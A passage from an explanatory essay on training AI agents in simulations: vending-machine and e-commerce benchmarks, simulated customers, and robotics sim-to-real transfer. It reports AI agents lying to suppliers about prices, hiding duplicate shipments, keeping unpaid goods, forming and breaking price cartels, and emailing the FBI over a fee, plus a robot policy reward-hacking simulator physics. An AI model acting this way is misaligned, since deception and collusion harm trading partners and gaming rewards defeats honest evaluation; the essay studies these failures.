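5. It ends the day, and a formula works out the sales from the prices, the weather, the season, the day of the week and the variety on offer.

A run ended after 2,000 messages, or once the agent had failed to pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score was net worth, which counted unsold stock at its wholesale price.

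Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218 over five runs, while the one person who tried the task finished with $844. But Sonnet's worst run ended at $476 with no sales. It went wrong when Sonnet tried to stock goods that hadn't arrived yet. Sonnet then announced that the business had closed, and when the account was still charged the $2 fee, it emailed the FBI to report a cybercrime. After a similar mistake, Claude 3.5 Haiku demanded that a supplier pay it $30,926.50 within one second.

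Most of the failed runs started when the agent, knowing the delivery date, tried to stock the machine that morning, before the goods had arrived. Waiting until later in the day would have solved the problem. Backlund and Petersson found little evidence that the agents failed because their working memory had filled up. On average, Sonnet stopped selling 51 days after its memory filled, and across nine models the correlation between the two dates was only 0.167.

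The scoring rule also had a fault. In Sonnet's best run, the agent kept ordering new products when it could have restocked from storage, and the score counted the growing inventory at full cost.

### Three larger simulations

*Vending-Bench 2*, from Andon Labs, the company Backlund and Petersson founded, scores a model only by the money it has in the bank after a simulated year. It adds suppliers who overcharge or go out of business, late deliveries, and customers who demand refunds. The best models now work steadily through the whole year, so the scores depend more on how cheaply they buy. GPT-6 Astra leads with an average of $15,515. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, four times as much, but no person has been shown to achieve this.

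In *E-Commerce Bench*, Fan, Shen and colleagues (2026) built a simulated online marketplace from the data of Taobao and Tmall, two Chinese shopping platforms owned by their employer, Alibaba. The agent can run four stores at once. The platform holds revenue from a shipped order for nine days, and then the agent has to withdraw it. Ten of the 90 test runs ended in bankruptcy. Agents were overdrawn on 177 mornings, and on 66 of those they already had enough money in the platform wallet to cover the shortfall.

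In *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), the agent manages 20 vending machines that share a warehouse. Stock expires, and each day's visit to a machine costs ¥35. An agent that restocks a machine too often can spend more on visits than it earns. A simple rule-based program, which reorders up to a target level and restocks weekly, finished with ¥211,000 and beat four of the five language models.

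| | Vending-Bench 2 | E-Commerce Bench | AutoVend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | one vending machine | up to four online stores | 20 vending machines |
| Simulated time | one year | one year | 180 days |
| Suppliers | played by a language model | scripted, with a model writing the words | no bargaining |
| Demand | invented by a language model | based on platform data | fitted to real sales, except for the response to price |
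| Score | money in the bank | bank balance plus money held by the platform | cash plus unexpired stock at cost |
| Starting money | $500 | ¥100,000 | ¥40,000 |
| Best average | $15,515 (GPT-6 Astra) | ¥1,431,000 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | ¥309,000 (GPT-6.1 Sol) |

The final balance leaves out much of how an agent made its money. In E-Commerce Bench, about a quarter of the suppliers are fraudulent. GPT-5.6 Sol spent 18.5% of its purchasing money with them and still came first, while Claude Opus 4.7 spent only 0.1% and finished with ¥259,000. Fraud costs the agent fairly little in this simulation, because a supplier who ships short still delivers 60% to 70% of the order. Training a model on the final balance would therefore do little to teach it to screen suppliers.

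### Suppliers, rivals and luck

A supplier played by a language model can respond to anything the agent writes, which makes bargaining more lifelike. But the agent can also talk it into a price that no real company would accept, and its prices vary from run to run. In Fan and colleagues' simulation, a fixed program with a hidden minimum price makes every decision for the supplier, and a language model only puts the decision into words. For one item, the supplier opens at ¥149.81 and never goes below ¥101.27.

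The market is also repeatable, so two agents that take the same actions end the year with the same amount of money, which keeps luck out of GRPO's comparisons. But a model trained on a fixed market could memorize which suppliers cheat and the lowest prices the others will accept. Training would therefore require many markets with different suppliers and prices. In AutoVend, luck seems to matter little, since the rule-based program's results varied by only about 1% across three random versions of demand.

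Scores are harder to interpret when agents compete, because the same conduct might earn quite a different amount against other rivals. In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and undercut one another. GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428 alone and $10,530 against Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

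### How the demand curve picks the winner

Suppose a drink costs the agent $1, and ten customers a day buy it at the usual price of $2. A common way to model the effect of price is

$$\text{sales} = 10 \times \left(\frac{p}{2}\right)^{-\varepsilon}$$

where p is the price and ε, the elasticity, measures how sensitive customers are to it. Daily profit is (p − 1) times sales. Here is the profit at three prices:

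| Elasticity (ε) | Price $1.40 | Price $2.00 | Price $3.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $6.83 | $10.00 | **$10.89** |
| 2.4 | $9.42 | **$10.00** | $7.56 |
| 3.5 | **$13.94** | $10.00 | $4.84 |

Each price wins under one of the assumptions. If c is the cost of the drink, the best price of all is

$$p^* = \frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon - 1}\,c$$

which gives $3.00, $1.71 and $1.40 for the three elasticities. If the elasticity is 1 or less, a higher price always earns more. So the person who chooses ε has already decided whether a good shopkeeper sells a lot cheaply or a little at a high price.

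In the first Vending-Bench, GPT-4o generated each product's price elasticity, usual price and base sales. Shi and colleagues fitted their demand model to sales records from 99 real machines and tested it on eight later weeks. Total simulated sales came within 0.7% of the real total. For single machines in single weeks, the errors added up to 47% of sales, compared with 56% for a forecast that repeated each machine's recent average. The test used the usual prices, so it couldn't show how customers respond to a price change. Shi and colleagues set the elasticities themselves, between 2.4 and 3.5, and state that nobody has validated them.

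GPT-6.1 Sol illustrates the difficulty, because it made the most money in AutoVend but also had by far the largest pricing error, at about ¥30 of lost profit per machine per day. That error is measured against the best prices under the assumed elasticities. If real customers are more or less sensitive to price than assumed, the model's prices might be better or worse than measured.

E-Commerce Bench also depends on these choices, even though it uses real data. In some product categories, sales fall when the price rises above or drops below the usual one, so a discount loses customers. The simulation also limits how much each category and store can sell. For one accessory on a promotion Saturday, those limits cut expected sales from 128 to 9.

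### When lying pays

In Vending-Bench 2, the agent is told that its operators will judge it only on its bank balance. Andon Labs has read the runs for misconduct. The company counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context or the model's reasoning shows it made the number up.

In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying its supplier $1.35 for a soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, a price it had requested and been refused. Andon Labs reports that the competing supplier matched the false price. In another run, the model took the prices it had actually paid, lowered them by about 21%, and presented the results as its previous supplier's charges. Grok 4.7 lied to suppliers and rivals, and its notes included a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had never paid for.

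The accounts record the soda's lower price but not the lie the agent told to get it. Training on the balance with GRPO would therefore tend to reinforce the lie along with the rest of the run.

Competing agents sometimes collude. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its Arena games, while Opus 5.5 considered colluding about thirty times and rejected it every time. In five earlier games, only Claude Fable 5 started a cartel. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* quotes reasoning in which the model calls its plan "technically collusion" before going ahead. An agent can also profit from breaking such an agreement. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a July 2026 game in which GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. Sol finished first with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with about $7,000,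 according to TechFeed.

These cases show that a profit score can reward misconduct, but they don't show that misconduct is the best way to get a high score. GPT-6 Astra has the highest average, and Andon Labs never caught it lying. Opus 4.8 behaved better than earlier Claude models but earned less (Andon Labs, *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, 2026). However, the models differ in many other ways, and all had finished training before the test. A fairer experiment would train copies of one model to increase the account balance, with and without a penalty for lying, and compare their conduct and earnings.

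The builder can also make lying less profitable. In E-Commerce Bench, the program that sets prices reads only the agent's offers, acceptances and refusals, so citing a rival's quote has no effect on the price, whether the quote is real or invented. As a result, the agent can't learn to use an honest quote as leverage. Penalizing lies would preserve ordinary bargaining, but someone would have to detect them. Under Andon Labs' definition, that means comparing each claim with what the model had seen, which is much harder than reading a bank balance.

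### Shops with real customers

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs tested the idea in a real business with Project Vend, a small shop in Anthropic's office run by Claude 3.7 Sonnet under the name Claudius. Its tools included web search, notes and control over prices, according to *Project Vend* by the software developer Simon Willison. Staff could also write to it on Slack, the company's chat system. By August, AI agents were running seven machines in the offices of AI and related companies. Customers could ask the agents for new products and place custom orders, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025).

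The first Vending-Bench offered only snacks and used a demand formula for its customers. They couldn't ask for anything, so the simulation couldn't test whether an agent would turn down a customer's bad idea. In December 2025, Anthropic and the *Wall Street Journal* set up a real kiosk in the newspaper's office with $1,000, one agent to run it and another to act as its chief executive. The first agent ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that these decisions ruined it financially, which the second agent didn't prevent.

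Andon Labs drew on its experience with real vending machines when it added difficult suppliers and demands for refunds to Vending-Bench 2. The simulations still omit some consequences of misconduct. A real supplier who discovers a lie can stop dealing with the shop or warn others, and companies that fix prices can face prosecution. An agent that fixes prices in the Arena faces no penalty and ends the year with more money.

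None of these projects trained a model on simulated accounts and then measured how well it ran a real business. They also don't cleanly compare one model in both settings, since Backlund and Petersson tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the first office shop used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Shi and colleagues cite another simulated store, StoreBench, whose title says it is for training as well as evaluation, but a better score in a simulation wouldn't show that a model had become better at running a real business.

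Training this way would also be expensive. A simulated year in Vending-Bench 2 takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages and costs $104 in fees with GPT-6 Sol, or $810 with GPT-6 Astra. A GRPO group of eight attempts would cost $832 with Sol or $6,480 with Astra, and would give the developer only eight final balances to train on.

A real-world test would be simpler. A company with 20 vending machines could let the trained model run 10 of them, chosen at random, and the untrained model run the rest. After six months, the company could compare the profits, the refunds each model refused and the claims each made to suppliers.

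## Simulated customers and users

In the kettle example, the customer gave her postcode, the fault and the month of purchase in her first message. Many real customers would write "my kettle is broken" and wait for questions. The agent would then have to find out which kettle they meant and confirm who they were. An adviser also has to ask questions, since only the retailer's owner knows how much delay would be acceptable.

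Training an agent to talk with customers or colleagues takes more conversations than people can supply. For example, a GRPO group of eight attempts needs eight customers with the same problem. Developers therefore use a user simulator, a language model that plays the customer or colleague. The agent learns what works on the simulator, which may not work on real people.

### How τ-bench supplies a customer

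Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, set out a design that later tests have extended. A task runs like this:

1. The simulator receives an instruction that describes the customer's goal and constraints. The agent never sees it.
2. The simulator and the agent exchange messages until the simulator ends the conversation.
3. Between messages, the agent uses tools to read and change the company's records, and it must follow the company's policy. The retail version has 1,000 orders and 15 tools, seven of which can change records, according to *CAST* (2026), a paper on training tool-using agents.
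4. An end-state check of the database gives 1 or 0.

A simulated customer may phrase the same request differently each time, so one success is weak evidence that an agent is reliable. Yao and colleagues therefore report pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at a task. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time has a 41% chance of succeeding four times in a row.

The original τ-bench has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. Its 2025 successor, τ²-bench, adds 114 telecom tasks in which the customer also has tools (*MUA-RL*, 2025). This suits technical support, where the agent may need the customer to do something on their own phone.

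### What changed when people played the customer

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University (2026) replaced the simulator with 451 people, who read the hidden instructions, played the customers and rated the agent afterwards. Together they held three conversations for each of the 165 tasks, or 495 in total. Then 31 language models played the same customers with the same agent, which ran on GPT-5.2.

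To compare the two, the researchers defined a User-Sim Index, which runs from 0 to 100 and averages six scores. Four of them cover behaviour: style, the amount of information given, clarification, and reactions to errors. Each behavioural score averages several simple measures, such as the share of messages containing "please" or "thanks". If a measure has the value M for the simulator and H for people, its score is

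$$\frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}\times 100$$

For example, 29.0% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's. The score is therefore 2 × 1.0 / (29.0 + 1.0), or 6.7 out of 100. The fifth score compares the agent's success rates with simulated and real customers on tasks of similar difficulty, and the sixth compares the ratings the two groups gave.

The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 on the index, compared with 92.7 when the researchers compared groups of people with one another. The index averages over many conversations, so a simulator that is polite at the right rate but at the wrong moments could still get full marks for politeness. It also uses ratios, so a behaviour found in 1% of one side's messages and 2% of the other's scores 67, the same as one found in 40% and 80%.

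More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers. Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, below the much weaker Claude 3 Haiku at 61.8, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7, below the older Gemini 2.0 Flash at 74.7. OpenAI's models were the exception and tended to improve. Similarly, in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026), GPT-5 did little better than an untrained 8-billion-parameter model at imitating particular people's messages. One likely reason is that developers train general models to be clear and helpful, while customers are often unclear and unhelpful.

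### Four differences in behaviour

The simulators wrote too much and too politely. In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier and the agent asks for a name and postcode. The person playing the customer typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o gave the same details in a full sentence that began "Sure! My name is". Overall, 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's.

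Simulated customers gave the agent more information than human ones did. In one example, the agent asked a person which order a purifier belonged to, and the person answered "I am not sure". The customer simulated by GPT-4o confirmed the item, the order number and a refund through PayPal in one message. The simulated conversation took three turns and the human one took eight, so an agent trained on the simulated version would get little practice at asking for missing details.

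Simulators did not match people in how much uncertainty they expressed. GPT-4o hedged in 14.6% of messages, twice the human rate. A person who wanted to swap a luggage set for a red one asked, "Is that even possible?" and then gave a name and postcode. In the same task, GPT-4o's simulated customer suggested it was cursed with bad luck and said it hoped the next email address would work. UserLM-8B, a model built to imitate users, expressed certainty ten times as often as people did.

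The fourth difference was in how customers responded to errors. In an airline task, the customer wanted to change a trip from New York to Chicago, but the agent found the wrong reservation. The human customer replied "Wrong reservation" twice. The customer simulated by GPT-4o apologized, asked for help finding the trip, and told the agent to add three bags to a booking that the agent had just described as a trip between Seattle and Dallas. The evidence for this difference is weaker than for the others because the researchers counted angry or yielding phrases in all messages without checking whether an error had come first.

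All this makes the agent's job easier. It succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. Its success rate was higher with most general-purpose simulators, reaching as much as 77.8%, but lower with the four models built specifically to imitate users. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower rates to those models' difficulty following the instructions. UserLM-8B, for example, sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent.

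Newer models seem to have the same problem. In *MIMESIS*, a study done at Meta, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) report that a GPT-5.5 agent succeeded 82.4% to 84.4% of the time when three leading models simulated the customers. They give the same agent's success rate with people as 63.6%. Zhou and colleagues measured exactly the same rate with GPT-5.2, so if Phan and colleagues reused that figure, some of the gap comes from GPT-5.5 being the better agent.

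### Generous ratings and a reward that people disagree with

Developers also use language models to rate conversations. When GPT-5.1 rated people's conversations with the agent, its overall scores exceeded people's by 18% of the scale. The gap was largest on whether the agent seemed human, at 1.11 points on a question with only three possible answers. On whether the agent had completed the task, GPT-5.1's ratings were slightly lower than people's.

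The end-state check did not match people's judgement either. People considered the task a success in 70.6% of the conversations that the check scored 0, and reported failure or only partial success in 33% of those it scored 1. The association between the two verdicts was 0.168 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ratings of efficiency, smoothness and willingness to use the agent again were almost the same for both scores.

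Some of the disagreement comes from faulty tasks. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the airline tasks lists known problems, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of the 50. The maintainers released corrected tasks in March 2026, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench*. Correct refusals may also contribute, because a customer who is refused a refund may report failure even when the agent followed the rules.

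People's ratings aren't the ground truth for the retailer either. A customer who is refunded for both kettles by mistake may be delighted, and only the database shows that the shop has lost $40. A developer who wants an agent that both customers and the shop can trust needs both the ratings and the end-state check. Training on the end-state check alone would leave out the customer's view.

### Whether the training helps real people

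A simulator can be unrealistic and still teach something useful. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, therefore judged simulators by the assistants they produced. They took one small assistant, a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters, and used GRPO to train a separate copy with each of four simulators. Everything else stayed the same, and all the simulators started from the same 14-billion-parameter model:

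- Plain role-play: instructions told the model to act as a user with a certain goal.
- Real opening: the first message came from a real user, and the model role-played the rest.
- Persona: the conversation again began with a real message, but the model also received a random description, such as an impatient user.
- Fine-tuned: the researchers trained the model to predict users' messages in about 269,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with ChatGPT models. It also began with a real message.

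The assistant didn't know the user's goal. After at most five exchanges, two models that knew the goal scored the conversation, and their average score was the reward.

The researchers tested the assistants on WildBench, which has 1,024 real conversations, each with a checklist for marking the next reply. They also ran every assistant with every simulator and scored the conversations from 0 to 100. Finally, 283 people worked on a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. For at least five turns, they saw replies from two unnamed assistants side by side and chose the better one.

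| Simulator used in training | Wins against untrained assistant, WildBench | Wins against untrained assistant, people | Score with plain role-play | Score with fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 68.5 | 60.9 |
| Plain role-play | 55.4% | 50.6% | 88.5 | 72.9 |
| Real opening | 59.9% | not tested | 87.6 | 78.2 |
| Persona | 61.3% | not tested | 87.6 | 80.3 |
| Fine-tuned | 68.4% | 58.1% | 88.7 | 82.5 |

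People did not prefer the assistant trained with plain role-play to the untrained one. They preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator to both, choosing it 58.1% of the time over the untrained assistant (95% confidence interval 54.3% to 61.8%) and 57.3% of the time over the assistant trained with role-play.

A developer who tested only with the plain role-play simulator could easily have missed the difference between the two trained assistants. They scored 88.5 and 88.7 with that simulator, and both looked like a large improvement on 68.5. The difference appeared only with a simulator that behaved more like a person. Testing with several simulators is therefore an easy way to catch an assistant that has learned one simulator's habits.

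The fine-tuned simulator helped most on open-ended tasks. Compared with plain role-play, it raised the share of checklist items satisfied by 12.9 points in creative writing and 10.2 in editing, but made no significant difference in mathematics or coding. The human test covered only writing in English and used a very small assistant, so a larger assistant might gain more or less.

Some evidence also favours prompted simulators. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) reports that UserRL, a 2025 project that trained agents with simulated users, confirmed its gains in tests with real people. UserRL first trained its agents on examples, so the simulated users may not account for all of the gains.

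### Remedies and the evidence for them

Training the simulator on real conversations has the best support, since it is the only remedy here that a controlled experiment has shown to affect people's preferences. Increasing the fine-tuned simulator's size to 32 billion parameters raised the assistant's win rate on WildBench from 68.4% to 75.0%, while using a larger role-playing model made no significant difference. *AutoSim* (2026) found a similar limit to prompting in search, where simulated users wrote 37.5 words per message and real ones 12.8. Changing the model's weights closed this gap after better prompts had failed to.

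However, the training conversations have to resemble the simulator's intended task. Suh and colleagues warn that their simulator may do badly in τ-bench, because it was trained on open-ended chat and struggles with long instructions. UserLM-8B's score of only 62.0 on the User-Sim Index supports this warning, since it was trained in much the same way.

Phan and colleagues tried to cover both chat and service work. They trained a 9-billion-parameter simulator on real conversations, including some in which users had explained why they wrote each message. Agents trained with it did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 under all nine test simulators, none of which was used in training. The average score rose from 26.10 to 29.54. This shows that the skill carries over to other simulators, but they didn't test the agents with people.

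Varied personas are easier to add, but the evidence for them is weak. In Suh and colleagues' experiment, the persona version beat plain role-play, but most of that gain came from the real opening message. In a direct comparison with the real-opening version, personas won 51.0% of the time, which is within the margin of error. Zhou and colleagues wrote a prompt for GPT-5-mini that asked for exactly the habits the simulators lacked, such as revealing information slowly and getting frustrated. They tried it on 50 tasks:

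| Measure | People | Standard prompt | Persona prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite messages | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Messages showing emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| User-Sim Index | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

The simulated customer became less polite but far too hesitant, and showed less emotion after being prompted to show more. Adding examples to the prompt doesn't necessarily fix this either. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) included 14 human messages in the prompt for simulated players of a board game, but the simulated players still named exact squares more often than people did.

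A builder can also make simulated customers difficult. Phan and colleagues listed 13 awkward habits found in real conversations, including changing the requirements halfway through and refusing to answer questions. They rewarded their simulator for showing a chosen habit naturally and at a sensible moment, and penalized it for merely announcing the habit. Their comparison of agents tests the whole simulator, so it's unclear how much the difficult behaviour contributed. The task must also remain possible. If the kettle's owner never gives her postcode, no agent can issue the refund, and the attempts are wasted.

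Zhou and colleagues recommend checking any simulator against a small human sample. People would repeat some easy and some hard tasks from each domain, and the builder would report whether the conclusions still hold. The conversations used to improve the simulator must be separate from those used to test it. Zhou and colleagues did not test how small the sample can be. As a rough estimate, 100 human conversations at a success rate near 64% give a margin of error of about 9 points, enough to notice an inflation of 14 points. Telling apart two agents whose true success rates differ by 5 points would take about 700 conversations with each.

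The sample should cover behaviour as well as success. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched people's success rates at each level of difficulty almost as closely as groups of people matched one another, but it scored only 61.9 on the index. An agent trained with it would succeed about as often as it should, but it would practise on customers who behave differently from the shop's real ones.

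## How robots trained in simulation were made to work in the world

Few of the simulated shops and customers described so far were tested outside the simulation. Robotics researchers have thirty years of such tests, because they can load a policy onto a real robot and measure what happens. They train in simulation because one computer can run thousands of simulated robots at once, and none of them can break or hurt anyone. But the policy often does worse on the real robot than in simulation. This happens because the simulation differs from the world, and roboticists call those differences the reality gap.

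### A robot that slid along walls

In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) trained policies to drive a small wheeled robot to a given point in an unfamiliar room. At each step the policy received a camera image and the distance and direction of the goal. It could turn 30 degrees, move forward 25 cm or stop, and it succeeded if it stopped within 20 cm of the goal.

In the Habitat simulator, a robot that drove into a wall slid along it, as characters do in many video games. The score rewarded short routes, and Habitat measured each move as a straight line from start to end, even if that line passed through a wall. A policy could therefore drive into a corner and get credit for a shorter route than any real robot could take. Policies that relied on sliding failed badly in the world, because a real robot's bump sensors stop it when it touches a wall.

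This is reward hacking that exploits errors in the simulator's physics. Many such errors arise when objects touch. In their review *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) explain that real materials deform under pressure, and that surfaces alternate between sticking and slipping. To run fast, simulators replace this behaviour with a few contact points and simple rules for friction. A person might never notice the resulting errors, but a policy that practises for 500 million steps, as each of Kadian and colleagues' did, is much more likely to find one that increases its reward.

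The review also defines a performance gap, which is how much a particular policy's results differ between the two settings. If J is the average total reward that policy π earns, then

$$\text{performance gap} = |J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)|$$

A policy trained in an inaccurate simulator can still perform about as well on a real robot as in simulation if it doesn't depend on the inaccurate parts. Researchers can therefore either correct the simulator or train a policy that tolerates its errors.

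### How much noise to simulate

The idea is older than modern reinforcement learning. Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested it on the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 5.8 cm across, in *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995). They measured the robot's sensors and motors and fitted equations to the results. They then evolved controllers in simulation by repeatedly copying and altering the best of a population of small neural networks.

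They ran this with no random noise in the simulated sensors and motors, with as much noise as they had measured on the real robot, and with twice as much. Afterwards they put each controller on the real robot and gave it a mark out of 10 for how closely its behaviour matched the simulation. Each figure is an average over five controllers:

| Task | No noise | Measured noise | Double noise |
|---|---|---|---|
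| Avoiding obstacles | 6.2 | 8.0 | 6.8 |
| Driving to a light | 5.6 | 7.8 | 5.4 |

In a simulation without noise, one controller learned to turn exactly 90 degrees every time, which let it circle the room forever. The real robot's turns were never exactly 90 degrees, so it drifted off course and hit obstacles on the side where its controller ignored the sensors.

Too much noise in the simulation caused a different failure. One controller drove forward only when the sensors on both sides gave a strong enough reading. The exaggerated noise pushed both readings up often enough to keep the simulated robot moving. On the real robot the readings stayed too low, and it jittered from side to side. The samples are small and the researchers scored the results themselves, but this case shows that a policy can depend on noise its builders added to make it robust.

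### Fitting the simulator to the machine

The most direct way to correct a simulator is to send the same commands to the real machine and the simulated one, and adjust the simulator until the movements agree. If θ stands for the simulator's adjustable properties, such as friction and mass, and s for the machine's position at each of T moments, the builder looks for

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left\|s_t^{\text{sim}}(\theta) - s_t^{\text{real}}\right\|^2$$

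In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI adjusted a simulated five-fingered hand to match a real one. The same commands had moved the two hands in visibly different ways. Part of the error came from the design of the simulated hand, where the last two joints of each finger bent by about the same amount. In the real hand, as in a human one, the joint nearer the palm bends first. Changing the friction or mass in the simulation would not have corrected this. The researchers added a simulated tendon and pulleys to each finger, then fitted the remaining properties, and report that the policy performed significantly better.

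A simulator can fit real data well and still have the wrong parameter values. Aljalbout and colleagues give the example of a robot pushing a block across a table, where greater mass and greater friction both increase the resistance. At a steady speed, the force needed is the friction coefficient times the weight, so a 1 kg block with a coefficient of 0.4 needs the same force as a 2 kg block with a coefficient of 0.2. A policy trained with the wrong pair of values would push the block correctly but might fail to lift it.

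### Learning how the motors behave

Sometimes nobody can write good equations for a part of the robot. Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, faced this with ANYmal, a four-legged robot about the size of a medium dog. Its rigid legs and good bearings behave much as textbook physics predicts. Its 12 motors, however, contain springs and layers of control software that delay and change the commands. They replaced the motor equations with a neural network:

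1. They moved the robot's feet up and down at various speeds while someone pushed it about, and recorded every joint 400 times a second. In under four minutes this gave more than a million samples.
2. They trained a small network to predict each joint's torque, or turning force. Its inputs were the joint's speed and the gap between its commanded and actual positions, at that moment and at 0.01 and 0.02 seconds earlier.
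3. They put the network into the simulator in place of the motors and kept ordinary physics for the rest of the body.
4. They trained a walking policy in this simulator, which took less than 11 hours on one personal computer, and ran it on the real robot.

The network's average error was 0.74 newton-metres on recordings it hadn't trained on. Assuming that motors deliver the requested torque instantly gave an error of 3.55. The network's error rose to 0.97 when the finished policies controlled the robot's walking, probably because the robot moved in ways the training data hadn't covered.

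To test whether the network mattered, Hwangbo and colleagues replaced it with either the instant-torque assumption or detailed motor equations that they had spent more than a week tuning, and repeated the training. In both cases the real robot shook violently and fell before taking a step. With the network, it followed commands for five minutes without falling. A separate policy trained for speed reached 1.58 metres per second in simulation and 1.5 on the real robot, which was 25% above ANYmal's previous record.

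As a precaution beyond the network, the researchers trained each policy on 30 versions of the robot, with the masses of its parts varied by up to 15%, because the designers' drawings left out cables and electronics. The policies kept working for more than three months, during which the robot became about 2 kg heavier and was given a motor with a spring three times as stiff.

### Training across many simulators

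Varying the simulator on purpose is called domain randomization. For each attempt, the program draws a new set of properties ξ from a chosen range of possibilities p(ξ), and training looks for the policy with the highest average reward over that range:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p(\xi)}\left[J_\xi(\pi)\right]$$

The aim is to vary the simulation enough during training that the policy handles the real world as one more variation, so no single simulator has to be right. Aljalbout and colleagues count a drone that learned to navigate in 2017 as one of the earliest uses of this approach.

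The difficulty is choosing the range. Suppose a wheeled robot notices an obstacle 2 metres ahead, and its builder is unsure of two things: the friction μ between the tyres and the floor, and the delay t before the brakes respond. At speed v, the robot stops after

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2\mu g}$$

where g, the acceleration due to gravity, is about 10 metres per second squared. The policy must choose one speed for all conditions. It earns its speed in metres per second if it stops in time and loses 10 points if it crashes. Each training run uses the ends of a range, so the robot meets four equally likely combinations of high or low friction and short or long delay. On the real floor, friction is 0.5 and the delay is 0.2 seconds:

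| Training range | Friction | Delay (seconds) | Best speed in training (m/s) | Stopping distance on the real floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.05 to 0.10 | 4.64 | 3.1 m (crash) |
| Moderate | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 2.98 | 1.5 m |
| Wide | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0 to 0.5 | 1.56 | 0.6 m |

In each case the best policy drives just slowly enough to stop in the worst combination. With the moderate range, for example, a robot driving at 3.62 would stop in only three of the four combinations. Its average reward would be 0.75 × 3.62 − 0.25 × 10, or about 0.2, compared with 2.98 for the slower speed.

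The robot trained on the narrow range crashes because that range doesn't include the real floor. The robot trained on the wide range, which does include it, drives at less than half the safe speed of 3.58 because it has also trained for ice and very slow brakes. Hwangbo and colleagues also note that randomization can reduce a policy's performance.

In OpenAI's earlier work with the hand, engineers had set the ranges themselves and kept returning to the real hand to test them. For the Rubik's Cube, Akkaya and colleagues automated the choice:

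1. Start each property at a single value, based on measurements of the real hand.
2. Pick one property and set it to the top or bottom of its current range. Draw all the others at random from theirs.
3. Let the policy try the task, and record how many goals it reaches.
4. After enough tries at that end of the range, take the average. If it is above an upper threshold, move that end outward by a fixed step. If it is below a lower threshold, move it back inward.

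The ranges covered friction, gravity, the size of objects, delays and much else. They widened as fast as the policy learned to cope, so training began with an easy problem and kept getting harder. However, the rule ignored which conditions the real hand would meet, so a lot of training could be spent on conditions that never occurred.

The project used about 13,000 years of simulated practice over several months, on 64 graphics processors and 920 machines with 32 processor cores each. The policy earned 5 points for each completed movement and lost 20 for dropping the cube. An ordinary program worked out which faces to turn, so the policy only had to learn how to handle the cube. The policy then solved the puzzle with a real robot hand, although it had never trained on one.

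### Adapting during use

A policy that can identify its current conditions doesn't have to be equally cautious in all of them. In the stopping example, the fastest safe speeds for the four combinations in the wide range are 1.56, 2.00, 3.00 and 6.00. A robot that could tell the combinations apart would average 3.14, about twice as fast as the robot that uses one speed for all four.

Rapid motor adaptation (RMA), a 2021 method for legged robots, trains a policy to adjust its movements to conditions such as friction and load. A simulator provides exact values for these, which a robot outdoors doesn't have. During training, RMA uses the values to teach a network to infer a compact description of the current conditions, which the policy takes as an input. On the real robot, the network infers this description from what the robot can sense.

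Akkaya and colleagues gave their policy a memory and expected it to learn to adapt from the variety of simulators, without a separate network for this. They reasoned that a network of limited size can't store a separate solution for every simulator, so it does better by learning to identify the one it is in. They report clear signs that the policy adjusted to the hand while handling the cube.

Adaptation works only if the robot gets evidence early enough. An emergency stop is too late to find out how slippery the floor is. The robot would need to test the floor by braking gently beforehand, and training would have to reward this enough to make up for the lost time.

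### Mixing simulated and real data

A little more training in the real world can fix a policy that is slightly wrong after training in simulation. Jakobi and colleagues describe an earlier project in which controllers evolved in simulation for the Khepera robot worked poorly on the real robot until the researchers continued evolving them there for a few generations.

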